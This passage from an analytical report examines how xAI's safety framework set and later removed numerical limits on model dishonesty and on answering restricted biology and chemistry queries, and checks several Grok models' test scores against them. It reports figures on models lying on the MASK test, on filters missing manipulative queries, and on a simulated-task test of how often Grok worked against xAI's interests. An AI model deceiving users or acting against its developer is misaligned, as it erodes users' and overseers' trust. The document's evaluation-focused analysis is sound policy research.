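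A company can therefore exceed even a loose limit. Grok 4 had seven points to spare, but that margin was too small for a range of models whose scores differed by almost 30 points. A company that was hedging would have set the limit with its worst model in mind. xAI may not have thought that far ahead, or it may have expected no penalty for a miss. The framework was voluntary at the time, so k in the simple model was probably low.

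Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness turn reasoning on and add an honesty instruction. According to the framework, xAI already instructed its models not to deceive users, but the company reported that the instructions it deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained nothing explicit about deception. (Elsewhere in the same document it wrote that they did.)

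In its reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 scored one percentage point below the limit, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With 1,000 independent questions and a true rate near 49 per cent, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.6 points, so another set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

The limit of 1 in 20 is harder to check. xAI based it on an internal set of queries developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did not say whether it applied when users tried to trick the model. The Grok 4 report gives answer rates of 0 to 1 per cent, but these are for a broad set of criminal requests. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology queries and no restricted chemistry queries, but 20 and 12 per cent respectively when the queries included an attempt to manipulate it. The model itself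 may have refused some of the queries that the filter missed. xAI therefore probably met the limit for ordinary queries, but the figures do not show whether it did so for manipulative ones.

### The limits under SB 53

By the time SB 53 took effect, xAI knew that two of its models had exceeded the limit on dishonesty, at least in some settings. On 30 December, xAI (2025) published a new framework that kept both limits word for word, and stated that it complied with the Californian law. The hedging explanation predicts that xAI would instead have raised or deleted the dishonesty limit before a court could enforce it.

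Most of the changes brought the text closer to the law. For example, xAI adopted the statutory definition of catastrophic risk and added a step to review these risks before using a model widely inside the company. It also repeated its plan to add more thresholds, though it had added none since August.

xAI may have kept the numbers for several reasons. Its latest model was just inside the limit on dishonesty, and the clause about benefits offered a defence if a later model exceeded it. The fine was small for a company of xAI's size. The company may also have updated the old text in a hurry. Whatever the reason, xAI did not immediately promise less once its promises had legal force, which counts against the strongest version of the hedging explanation.

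The limit on dishonesty soon became easier to meet. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported a rate of 27 per cent, an overhang of 23 points below the limit. The framework set that limit on the original MASK test, but xAI used a modified version and did not explain the changes. The same table lists Grok 4 at 43 per cent, its score on the original test, so it is unclear how far the two rates are comparable.

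xAI had also begun to use a more relevant kind of test. It placed Grok 4.20 in detailed simulated tasks and measured, among other things, how often the model worked against xAI's interests. The rate was 4 per cent, down from 12 per cent for Grok 4. xAI could have tightened its old limit or set one for the new test, as the two-period model would predict for a party that had learned what it could achieve. It did neither.

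### The June 2026 rewrite

The framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and sets no other numerical threshold for releasing a model. xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" that the document does not describe. The sections on individual risks no longer name any of the tests.

Other parts of the text are stricter. xAI has removed the clause about benefits outweighing risks and added harmful manipulation to the framework. Its security goal must now take account of insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas the old text promised only to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. But the new promise on dishonesty, like OpenAI's, is much harder to check than the old one. An outsider with a list of test scores could have caught xAI breaking the old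 promise.

xAI gave no reason for the change in the framework. The texts compared here account for only three of the four revisions that Zhu counted, so the limits may have disappeared in a version between December and June.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later, gave the closest thing to an explanation. The company now used MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The answer in which the model plays a marketing assistant advertising mammoths might therefore no longer count as a lie. Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent on this version, and xAI described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

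### Possible reasons for removing the numbers

xAI's models were not failing when it removed the limits. Grok 4.20 had passed the one on dishonesty easily. In July, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse about 2 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 3 per cent of those on chemistry, which would also have been within the old limit if the queries were similar. Deleting the limits therefore gave xAI no immediate relief, but it gave the company more freedom with later models. This fits hedging. SB 53 had made a missed number easy for a prosecutor to prove, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February had shown that outsiders were comparing test results with frameworks. As with OpenAI, though, the fear would be of an unexpected breach.

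The EU code explains much of the new structure. xAI cites it in two footnotes and no longer mentions California's law. OpenAI organised its May 2026 document under the same headings, from identifying "systemic risk" to deciding whether to accept it. But OpenAI published its risk tiers, so the European format did not require xAI to omit its own.

The tiers may exist in a fuller document that xAI has not published. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that the model scores below them, but the published text defines none. Grok 4.6 scored 67 per cent on VCT, so if xAI has a threshold for that test, it must be higher than 67 per cent. The example threshold in the 2025 draft was 15 per cent.

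Doubts about MASK would be a good reason to drop the limit on dishonesty, and the new scoring rule suggests that xAI had such doubts. But they would not explain why xAI also dropped the limit on restricted queries, which had nothing to do with MASK. xAI also did not set a limit on the corrected test. It could have promised to stay below 5 per cent, which Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 (at 1.9 per cent) would both have done comfortably.

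The most direct evidence of why xAI removed the numbers would be the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change, if xAI has published one, or the company's internal drafts. If its lawyers asked to remove the numbers while its engineers kept using them to approve releases, hedging would be the likely explanation. If the fuller document that EU officials receive contains limits at least as strict as the old ones, the rewrite was probably a change of format, although xAI would still have chosen to withhold those limits from the public. A new public limit on a better honesty test would suggest that xAI had lost confidence in MASK rather than in numerical promises.
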